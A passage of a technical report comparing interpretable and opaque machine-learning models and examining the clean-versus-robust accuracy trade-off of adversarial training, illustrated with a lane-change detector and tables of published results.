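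### What a person can read in each kind of model

| Kind of model | What a person can read | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse decision tree | The series of tests behind each output and, if there are few leaves, the whole function | A small tree makes coarse distinctions |
| Rule list | An ordered list of if–then rules, of which the first that applies gives the output | A late rule applies only if all earlier ones fail, so long lists are hard to follow |
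| Additive model | One curve for each input, and a heat map for any pair of inputs the designer adds | It misses combinations of inputs beyond those pairs |
| Symbolic regression | A formula | A short formula can miss fine patterns |
| Concept-bottleneck network | Named concepts found in an image, and how they lead to the output | The step from pixels to concepts is opaque |
| Prototype network | Patches of training images that the new image resembles, and the weight of each | The network's measure of resemblance is opaque |

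The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the additive model that appears most often in recent comparisons. Training cycles through the inputs many times, and at each step it fits a very small tree to the remaining error using only one input. The trees for each input add up to a curve that an engineer can plot.

Concept-bottleneck and prototype networks for images are only partly interpretable. A concept-bottleneck network for birds might first output "yellow wing" and "hooked beak" and then use a simple model to derive the species from those concepts. A person can correct a wrong concept and see how the output changes, but can't tell why the network detected a hooked beak. A prototype network may treat two image patches as similar for reasons that no person can see.

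Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask whether all models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable. They clearly aren't, since a decision tree with 500 leaves is harder to follow than one with five. It helps to separate three properties. A person can work through the whole of a simulatable model to calculate its output. A decomposable model has parts that a person can understand one at a time. An algorithmically transparent model follows an open procedure, such as finding the most similar stored examples, even if no compact description of the function exists.

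The assessor's task determines which property the model needs. An assessor who must list every condition under which the detector outputs "lane keeping" needs a simulatable model, such as a small tree. An additive model is enough for an assessor who only has to confirm that the alarm never becomes less likely as sideways speed rises. The assessor can check this on one curve, provided that sideways speed doesn't also appear in a pairwise term. The team then doesn't have to use the smallest possible model.

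### Interpretable methods compared with one another

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. Nine predict a number (regression) and seven predict one of two labels (classification). Four techniques appear in both groups, so the study covers twelve different techniques, including linear models, trees, nearest neighbours, EBMs and symbolic regression.

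The researchers tuned each method separately on each dataset, with at most 50 trials per setting, and kept the models fairly readable, for instance by limiting ordinary trees to a depth of six. They scored regression with R², the share of the target's variation that the predictions account for, and classification with F1.

The ranking was stable across the 137 regression datasets, with EBMs first. The second group consisted of symbolic regression, an additive neural network called IGANN, and polynomial regression with a penalty that removes unneeded terms. Trees, nearest neighbours and ordinary linear models came last. The difference between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant in a test of raw scores instead of ranks.

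The 79 classification datasets produced no such ranking. EBMs had a slight advantage, naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did poorly, and the results of the rest overlapped. The researchers also tried to predict how hard a dataset would be from descriptors such as its size and how well its best input separates the classes. Their predictions reached an R² of 0.64 for regression but only 0.28 for classification. They could usually predict how two regression methods would compare, but rarely how two classification methods would. A lane-change detector is a classifier, so its engineers can't look up the right interpretable method and should expect to train several.

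The more readable or flexible methods took longer to train. A method that searches for provably optimal sparse trees took about 100 times as long as ordinary tree training, and produced much smaller trees that predicted slightly less well. Billa and colleagues call this extra time an "interpretability tax". It seems acceptable for most safety-related functions, since they capped each final training run at 300 seconds on one processor core. However, they warn that symbolic regression becomes impractical on very large datasets. Its relative performance also declined as datasets grew, apparently because its selection rule still favoured short formulas. Tripling the training time on ten of the larger datasets made almost no difference.

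The researchers also tested the methods under a shift in the targets. In regression, they removed one quarter of the range of target values from training and tested on that quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while trees and polynomial regression dropped in rank. The drop makes sense for trees, because they predict averages of the targets they saw in training. In classification, the researchers changed the share of positive examples by up to a factor of two, and the rankings again overlapped.

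A method that ranks high under shift may still perform much worse than it did before, because all the methods may have become much worse. The classification test also covers only a prior probability shift. A move from German to American motorways changes the inputs too, so these results aren't evidence about a new country.

### Interpretable methods compared with opaque ones

Billa and colleagues included no opaque models, so their results can't show what is lost by requiring interpretability. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. Their extensive search for good settings, with 68,500 model runs in total, reduces the risk of an unfair comparison. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive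 performance and interpretability for tabular data. Models don't have to be opaque to be highly accurate, then, though there may still be a gap on any particular dataset.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) measures the gap between the EBM and two opaque models, LightGBM and XGBoost, which add up many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It uses AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. On 24 real datasets, LightGBM averaged 0.9094 and the EBM 0.9080, with XGBoost within 0.0001 of the EBM. In 10,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative example, LightGBM would order about 14 more pairs correctly than the EBM. On 16 synthetic datasets, the EBM scored higher, with 0.9350 against 0.9301 for the better opaque model.

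The same study's own, more compact models trailed the three leaders by an average of 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC over all 40 datasets. On tabular data, then, replacing an opaque ensemble with an additive model may barely reduce performance, but moving on to a model that a person can take in at once may reduce it more.

However, boosted trees are no longer the strongest opaque models. TabPFN is a network pretrained on a great many other tables, which reduces the estimation error on a new one. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the best conventional method, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63 on a collection of regression datasets (lower is better), XGBoost had 3.30, and an EBM was between them. An EBM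 that matches boosted trees may therefore still perform worse than the best opaque model.

That EBM's result came partly from an opaque model. The researchers used a pre-trained network to find four pairs of inputs that matter in combination, then added those pairs to the additive model. The final function is still readable because the network isn't used to compute its outputs. This seems a good use for an opaque model in a project that needs a readable one.

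In other comparisons, less readable models perform better. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to have readable internal features beat the interpretable baselines on nearly all datasets and tied with logistic regression on one. It performed as well as XGBoost or slightly worse. The apparent loss of performance from choosing an interpretable model depends partly on which interpretable models a study includes.

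A safety team also has to look beyond averages such as AUC, which covers every possible alarm threshold. A lane-change detector operates at one threshold, where it may miss no more than 0.1% of cut-ins. Two detectors with almost the same AUC can produce very different numbers of false alarms at that miss rate, so the team should compare its candidates at that rate, on its own data.

The loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model is easier to see with images. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to recognise 200 species of bird. An ordinary network misclassified about 18% of the images. A concept-bottleneck network misclassified about 20% with its two steps trained together, and about 24% with them trained separately. Joint training lets the concept scores carry information other than the named concepts, so the more accurate version's scores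 are harder to trust. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck networks were at least as accurate as the ordinary one. These figures shouldn't be taken as today's gap, but they show that the loss of accuracy varies with the task even among image models.

Development time affects all these comparisons. Crook and colleagues treat it as a third quantity beside performance and explainability, because more time can improve both. They criticise Rudin for assuming months of work on the interpretable model's inputs without allowing the same effort for explaining the opaque model. A team can avoid this mistake by spending the same number of weeks on each approach and recording the results.

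### Finding a dangerous rule by reading the model

The best-known evidence that reading a model can prevent harm comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. A system that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk.

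The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). A model that used this pattern to send asthma patients home would have put them in danger. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they decided against using it because they worried that it might have learned similar patterns nobody had found.

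Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. Removing the rule would have lowered the model's clean accuracy. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on the data, and the asthma effect appeared again as a single visible term that an expert could remove.

This single case shows what people need in order to find such faults, though not how often they find them. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) separates understanding a model's structure from relating that structure to knowledge of the field. Anyone could read the asthma rule, but it took medical knowledge to see that it was dangerous. The readable rules also exposed a fault in the data that affected the neural network. A team that expects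 to choose an opaque model could still train a readable one first, as an inexpensive check on its data.

### Bounding how far a model departs from a trusted one

Reading depends on a person noticing something odd. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, automate part of the search. They start from a reference model that experts already trust, such as an established scoring rule, and look for the input on which the new model differs from it most:

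maximum deviation = the largest value of D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

Here f is the new model, f₀ is the reference, D is a measure of the difference between their outputs, and C is the certification set. C should contain every input the model could receive, however unlikely, because the calculation looks for the worst input, whereas a test set measures errors on typical ones.

A readable model's structure makes the calculation exact and fast. A decision tree has one constant output per leaf, so each leaf of one tree need only be compared with the overlapping leaves of the other. Two trees with 20 leaves each require at most 400 comparisons. For an additive model, if the inputs can vary independently within C, each input's contribution can be maximised separately, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

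Suppose a trusted rule gives a 2% probability of a lane change whenever a car's sideways speed is below 0.1 metres per second. The new model adds three contributions to get the log-odds of a lane change. Below that speed, sideways speed contributes at most −3, being near the lane marking at most +3, and a slow vehicle ahead at most +1. The total is therefore at most 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. The new model's probability exceeds the trusted rule's by at most 71 percentage points, and the engineer knows exactly which situation causes this difference.

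That difference may be a fault in the new model or in the old rule. Wei and colleagues found both kinds in their case studies. In a model of personal income, the search led to an odd dip in an EBM's curve for capital losses between 1,598 and 1,759 dollars, which was probably an artefact. In a model of mortgage approval, an EBM gave so much weight to a request for preapproval that it favoured applicants whose debts were too high under the reference tree. In another part of the mortgage data, the reference tree gave every applicant a probability of 65%, while the EBM's output varied in ways an expert might well prefer. The researchers therefore advise against choosing a model only because it has the smallest maximum deviation.

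The maximum deviation of an opaque model is harder, but not impossible, to bound. For ensembles of trees, the method gives upper and lower limits, which can still be informative. If a team can only query a model, it has to assume that the output doesn't change too abruptly between the inputs it tries. Even then, the guarantee improves slowly with more queries. After q queries, the upper limit on the gap between the largest deviation found and the true maximum shrinks roughly as (ln q / q) to the power 1/(v + 2), where v measures how widely the inputs with near-maximal deviation are spread. With v = 8, ten times as many queries reduce this limit by at most a fifth.

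The method needs a trustworthy reference, which few new functions have. The largest deviation may also occur at a physically impossible combination of inputs, so a team has to define C carefully. Still, being able to use this method is the clearest safety advantage of interpretable models, because the result doesn't depend on how attentively someone reads the model.

### Do people catch more errors when they can see the model?

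Experiments with people are less encouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either how it calculated its predictions or only the predictions. All versions made the same predictions, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from the presentation.

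People who saw a transparent model with two inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded these participants.

These results are consistent with the pneumonia case because the tasks differ. In the experiments, laypeople judged one prediction at a time, whereas in the pneumonia case expert medical researchers reviewed a whole model before anyone used it. The experiments are good evidence against relying on a transparent model to help a driver or operator catch errors as they happen, but much weaker evidence about whether transparency helps an assessor who has two days and the documentation.

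Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to evaluate interpretability: with real users on the real task, with people on a simplified task, or without people, using a substitute measure such as the number of leaves in a decision tree. Billa and colleagues used the third way, and only to compare models of the same family. A small tree is probably easier to check than a large one, but the apartment experiments show that such assumptions can be unreliable.

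A safety team can test, with modest effort, how well its assessors spot faults in a model. It could prepare ten versions of the lane-change model, plant one fault in each of five (for instance, a curve that falls where it should rise), and ask assessors who don't know the number of faults to find them. If they find only one, their review of the model shouldn't carry much weight in the safety case. If they find all five, the team has evidence that they can find that kind of fault, though perhaps not subtler ones.

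### Why a post-hoc explanation is weaker evidence

A team that chooses an opaque model can still produce explanations of its outputs, but these also involve a conflict between simplicity and accuracy. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studies surrogates, which are simple models that imitate an opaque one. A surrogate that people can understand may diverge significantly from the original, and a closer imitation may be too complicated to understand. A surrogate that is too simple gives wrong explanations without affecting the opaque model's test results, whereas a readable model that is too simple for its task makes errors that show up in its own test results.

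Suppose a small tree agrees with a neural network on 99% of cut-ins, and the detector in the earlier example is allowed to miss only 0.1% of them. The disagreements are ten times as common as the permitted misses, so every dangerous miss could be among the cases where the tree and the network disagree, and an assessor who approves the tree has learned very little about those cases.

It is also difficult to check whether an explanation is right because, as Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, there is usually no known correct explanation to compare it with. They propose checking that each method gives consistent explanations in comparable cases and that different methods agree with each other. These checks can expose a bad explanation, but they cannot prove that an explanation is right, since several methods may agree and all be wrong.

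Crook and colleagues defend explanations that use the model's internal structure rather than only its inputs and outputs. They cite a test of methods that highlight the important parts of an image, in which some methods responded to what the network had learned and others did not. They also argue that an incomplete explanation can still expose a fault, which a test can then confirm. If a heat map suggests that a network recognises lorries by the motorway signs behind them, an engineer can remove the signs from the images and see whether the output changes. A heat map that shows nothing suspicious gives the engineer nothing similar to test, so it adds little to a safety case.

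## Choosing whether to train against adversarial inputs, and what it costs

Inspecting a model can show that it has learned a wrong rule, but even a sensible rule may fail when somebody alters the inputs. The most widely studied remedy is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered inputs. It usually lowers clean accuracy, so it is mainly worth considering when a team has set a minimum robust accuracy because it faces a credible attacker.

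### Defining the threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) writes the permitted changes as a set Δ. In image research, Δ usually contains every change of size at most ε, where size can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, while the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

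Tsipras and colleagues note that the right Δ depends on the domain. Under the earlier requirement for the lane-change detector, the attacker is a driver who can alter one measurement, the sideways speed of their own car, by up to 0.2 metres per second. The image researchers' Δ is much larger because it allows small changes to every input, so a team that borrowed it would be defending against changes this driver cannot make.

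The attacker's knowledge can matter as much as the limit. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, and a black-box attacker does not. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with 88.6% accuracy on unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In black-box attacks, altered images prepared on an ordinary network reduced its accuracy only to 87.6%, and images prepared on a different robust network reduced it to 70.1%. A white-box attack of the same size reduced it to 49.1%. A safety team should normally assume a white-box attacker, because anyone who buys the vehicle may be able to extract the model.

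The team also has to define a correct output under attack. In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) separates three definitions that researchers often confuse. The output on the altered input may have to match the original input's label, the model's output on the original input, or the altered input's true label. The definitions give different results when an alteration changes the true label, as when someone edits a picture of a cat until it shows a dog. This report measures robust accuracy against the original label. That suits an attacker who only distorts a measurement, since the distortion doesn't affect whether the car changes lane.

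### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that the attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the largest L(x + δ, y; θ) for δ in Δ ]

Adversarial training alternates between finding a damaging change to each training example and adjusting θ to reduce the loss on the altered examples. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a small random change and repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Whenever a step goes beyond the limit, PGD moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. Zhang and colleagues used ten such steps for each CIFAR-10 image every time it came up in training.

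This searching typically makes adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues, although they cite newer algorithms that remove most of the extra time. The search is easier for the lane-change detector. If the attacker adds one constant error of at most 0.2 metres per second, the computer can just try 41 evenly spaced values.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, because the altered copies act as extra data. The benefit shrank as they added examples, and eventually the robust models became less accurate than the ordinary ones.

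### Setting the exchange rate with TRADES

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its output changes, so an attacker can flip them. The two add up to the robust error. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

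minimise over θ: the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × the largest L(f(x), f(x′)) for x′ within ε of x ]

The first term rewards correct outputs on unaltered inputs. The second penalises any difference between the model's output f(x) and its output on the worst nearby input x′, whether or not f(x) is correct. The weight 1/λ sets the exchange between clean and robust accuracy. Here are some of the results on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255):

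| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by less than 2 points and raises robust accuracy by about 11. Between 2 and 5, clean accuracy falls by 3.5 points and robust accuracy rises by only 2.4. On handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier. A team can't assume that the trade-off measured on another dataset will apply to its own, but it can train five or six models with different weights and plot their clean accuracy against their robust accuracy.

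If an error does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it, going from the lowest weight in the table to the highest reduces the total number of errors only when attackers alter more than about 28% of all inputs. No lane-change detector will face that many attacks. The argument for adversarial training in a safety-related function must therefore be that attackers choose the moment when an error does the most harm.

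### An example in which the trade-off is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which the trade-off remains no matter how much data or which training method is used. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With 100 weak features and η = 0.3, the sign of any one of them matches the label only about 62% of the time.

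Their average is far more informative. It has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1, so its sign is wrong only if it falls at least three standard deviations from its mean, towards zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

If an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.6, shifting all the weak features against the label changes the mean of their average from 0.3y to −0.3y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, because a value of +1 can be reduced only to 0.4. A classifier that uses this feature alone is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

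Combining the features more cleverly doesn't avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and at 96% it is at most 76%.

The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. The attack makes the weak features of a +1 example look like those of a −1 example. If the attacked example's strong feature is right, it looks the same as an unattacked −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. The strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so each additional point of clean error raises robust accuracy by at most 19 points.

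This trade-off is inherent, like the earlier one with the indicator lamp, because the inputs that an attacker can manipulate are also the most informative. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports that adversarial pretraining can also lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data, in simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input.

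These results prove that inherent trade-offs exist, but not that they exist in photographs or traffic data. Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in handwritten digits, at least for linear classifiers. The standard classifier gave weight even to weakly informative pixels, while the robust one gave none to pixels that were less informative than a certain threshold.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

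*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in the example, by moving a weak feature from η to −η, can produce an input that really does look like the other class. Under that paper's definition, such an input isn't a proper adversarial example. The objection works for pictures, where the label describes what the picture shows. It has less force for lane changes, where the label records whether the car cut in, even if the measurements were misleading.

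*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) makes a more general argument about r-separated datasets, in which any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, there is always a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an example by at most r, it stays within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so the output stays correct, apart from exact ties.

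They then measured the separation of four image datasets in ℓ∞ distance, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Usual attack limit ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

After the researchers set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, every distance is more than twice the attack limit. They conclude that the trade-off on such data is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods. In this report's terms, they argue for a practical trade-off.

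The proof is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they look. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the difference at the pixel where they differ most, so two separate photographs are nearly always far apart, whatever they show. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distribution. Building their ideal classifier would also require knowing where each class lies, including the images nobody has collected yet.

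For lane changes the assumption probably fails, because identical measurements can have different labels even without an attacker. A team can check how much an attacker adds to this overlap. Suppose two recordings have different labels and differ only in sideways speed, by up to 0.4 metres per second. An attacker who can change each speed by up to 0.2 metres per second can make the recordings identical, and no detector can then be right about both. If such pairs are common in the data, much of the trade-off is inherent, and the team shouldn't spend months looking for a better training method.

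### Does the gap come from too little data or poor methods?

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that the trade-off should vanish with unlimited data, because people can't see typical adversarial changes and are therefore accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Human performance may therefore show that a robust classifier can reach 95% accuracy, for example, but not that it can reach 99%.

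Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled examples. This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when data was scarce but harmed it as data increased. Both can be true if the gap opens at small sample sizes and then slowly shrinks. Neither result establishes how large the gap would eventually be.

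They also show how correct extra data can make a model worse. Suppose the true output is 1 × a + 0 × b, and the ordinary training data contain no information about a or b. A method that chooses the smallest weights that fit the data sets both weights to 0. Adding one correct example with a = 1, b = 1 and output 1 changes both weights to 0.5. This improves the weight on a but makes the weight on b wrong. If the variance of b in ordinary use is more than three times that of a, the average squared error rises. Examples from adversarial training can do the same, by correcting the model's behaviour near the training points while making it worse elsewhere.

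More data would correct the mistake, even without labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and a new model learns to match those labels even when the inputs are adversarially perturbed. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy in noise-free linear regression. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training improved both standard and robust accuracy compared with plain adversarial training at every sample size, and helped most when labelled data were scarce. It may be useful for a lane-change detector, because motorway recordings are cheap to collect but expensive to label.

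Better methods have also raised clean and robust accuracy together. Yang and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks fit their training data far better than new data. One network had 99.8% clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but 83.5% on the test images. They added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised a self-trained network's clean accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and its robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where two of the methods lost a little robust accuracy.

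In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), a better training recipe raised one transformer's clean accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, from 62.3% to 69.1%, and its robust accuracy from 28.8% to 34.6%. A second, stronger transformer gained only about a point on each. Part of the reported trade-off between clean and robust accuracy clearly came from how the models were trained, but the stronger model's smaller gain suggests that some of the improvement was possible because the first model started from a weak baseline.

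Weak baselines can hide the accuracy lost to adversarial training as well as exaggerate it. In *RobustART* (2021), mixing adversarial examples into training raised a transformer's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 70.0%. But 66.7% is a poor result for ordinary training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 80% to 83% for ordinary training of another family of transformers, and estimates that adversarial training lowers their accuracy by about 10 points. The gain in *RobustART* may well have appeared only because the baseline had room to improve.

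### How large the gap is now

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate an ordinary model would be. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers tested with a common set of attacks. The models fall into four tracks, each with its own dataset and attack limit. The gaps below are percentage-point differences in mean clean accuracy.

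| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
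| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The gaps to the best ordinary model range from 7.7 to 29.5 points, and those to a matched architecture from 3.5 to 17.5. The matched gap estimates the effect of adversarial training on a given network, while the gap to the best model estimates what a team gives up if it could otherwise deploy that model. The second gap also includes differences in network design, size and training data, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to adversarial training.

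The means include old and weak models, one of which trails the best ordinary model by almost 55 points. The most robust model in each track does better than the mean. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, it has 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's clean accuracy. On ImageNet, it has 62.1% robust accuracy and 78.8% clean accuracy, which is 12.2 points below the best ordinary model's. On CIFAR-100, the gap in clean accuracy is still 21 points.

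The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. This rise would be hard to explain if the whole accuracy gap between robust models and their baselines were inherent. A few robust models exceed their matched baseline, by 0.4 points at most.

Bunzel acknowledges several limits. He found an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture in only 90 cases. For 94 others he used a related network as a proxy, and two had no match. A proxy may be smaller than the robust network, which would make the gap look too small, but on CIFAR-100 the gap is larger with proxies than without. He also took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections instead of training the networks himself, so the two networks in each comparison may not have been tuned with equal effort.

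His filter for models without extra training data also seems unreliable, since the best ordinary accuracy on every track is the same with and without the filter. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so a team choosing now should look for newer ones before assuming these gaps still exist.

Experiments that train the same network both ways avoid the matching problem. With dropout, Yang and colleagues got 93.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from ordinary training and 84.7% from their most robust version, a gap of 9.2 points. The gap in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* is similar, at 10 points. For images with a small ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation, a loss of 5 to 15 points of clean accuracy is a reasonable first guess. These figures are all for images, so a lane-change team, whose inputs are tracked speeds and positions, will have to measure its own gap.

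### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

A team can also keep two models. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine an ordinary classifier g with a robust classifier h, without retraining either:

mixed score of class i = (1 − α) × gᵢ(x) + α × hᵢ(x), with α between 0.5 and 1

Here gᵢ and hᵢ are the probabilities that the ordinary and robust models give to class i. The researchers first replace the ordinary model's probabilities with 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest. When the models disagree, the mixture picks the robust model's choice only if the robust model gives that class a probability more than (1 − α)/α above the one it gives the ordinary model's choice. This margin is 0.25 when α = 0.8, but it rises to 1 when α = 0.5, so the mixture then always follows the ordinary model and has no robustness.

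The method works because robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. With α = 0.8, the robust model may favour a wrong answer on an unaltered image by a margin of 0.1, and the ordinary model outweighs it. Under attack, the ordinary model may give a wrong answer with full confidence, but a robust model that is right by a margin of 0.4 outweighs it. Bai and colleagues widen the difference in confidence with a transformation that has only three adjustable numbers. They choose these to maximise clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy above a set level, which suits a team with a minimum requirement for robustness.

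On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model of the time, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. In Bunzel's comparison, it has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model on the main CIFAR-10 track, at 4.3 points. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in single models therefore came partly from practical limits, and a team that can run two models should include a mixture among its candidates.

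However, an attacker can exploit the mixture itself. Once the ordinary model is wrong, the attacker only has to make the robust model less confident, not wrong. Bai and colleagues therefore designed attacks specifically against the mixture. Anyone who changes the mixture or the models in it should repeat that work.

### When a robustness score is too high

An attack can find errors but can't prove that there are none. A tested robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a feeble attack produces a flattering score. Zhang and colleagues attacked the same two CIFAR-10 networks with several methods, using the same limit:

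| Attack | Robust accuracy, network with 1/λ = 1 | Robust accuracy, network with 1/λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.1% | 56.6% |
| DeepFool | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| C&W | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| L-BFGS | 84.4% | 81.6% |

The second network's score ranges from 56.4% to 81.6%, depending on the attack. The weaker attacks also reverse the ranking and put the first network ahead, apparently because they seldom succeed, so the scores mostly reflect clean accuracy, which is higher for the first network. A team that used one of these attacks would choose the less robust network and believe that it had tested for robustness.

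Some defences have the subtler fault of hiding gradients. Attacks such as PGD search for damaging inputs by following the slope of the loss. If a defence makes that slope flat, jagged or random, the attack fails to find those inputs even though they still exist. Zhang and colleagues list five such defences for CIFAR-10 whose robust accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% once other researchers adapted their attacks.

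RobustBench reduces the problem by using AutoAttack, which combines four white-box and black-box attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing tool that looks for hidden gradients before the main test. One check compares white-box and black-box results. If a black-box attack does better, gradients may be hidden, because the white-box attacker knows more and should do at least as well. The tool then tests each model at several limits and under three norms, since a model that resists many tiny changes may still fail on a few large ones.

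A team should test every candidate with the same strong attacks and let someone other than the model's designer try to break it. The team should also raise the attack limit until accuracy falls to nearly zero. If accuracy never falls that far, the attack is probably flawed.

### Tested and certified robustness

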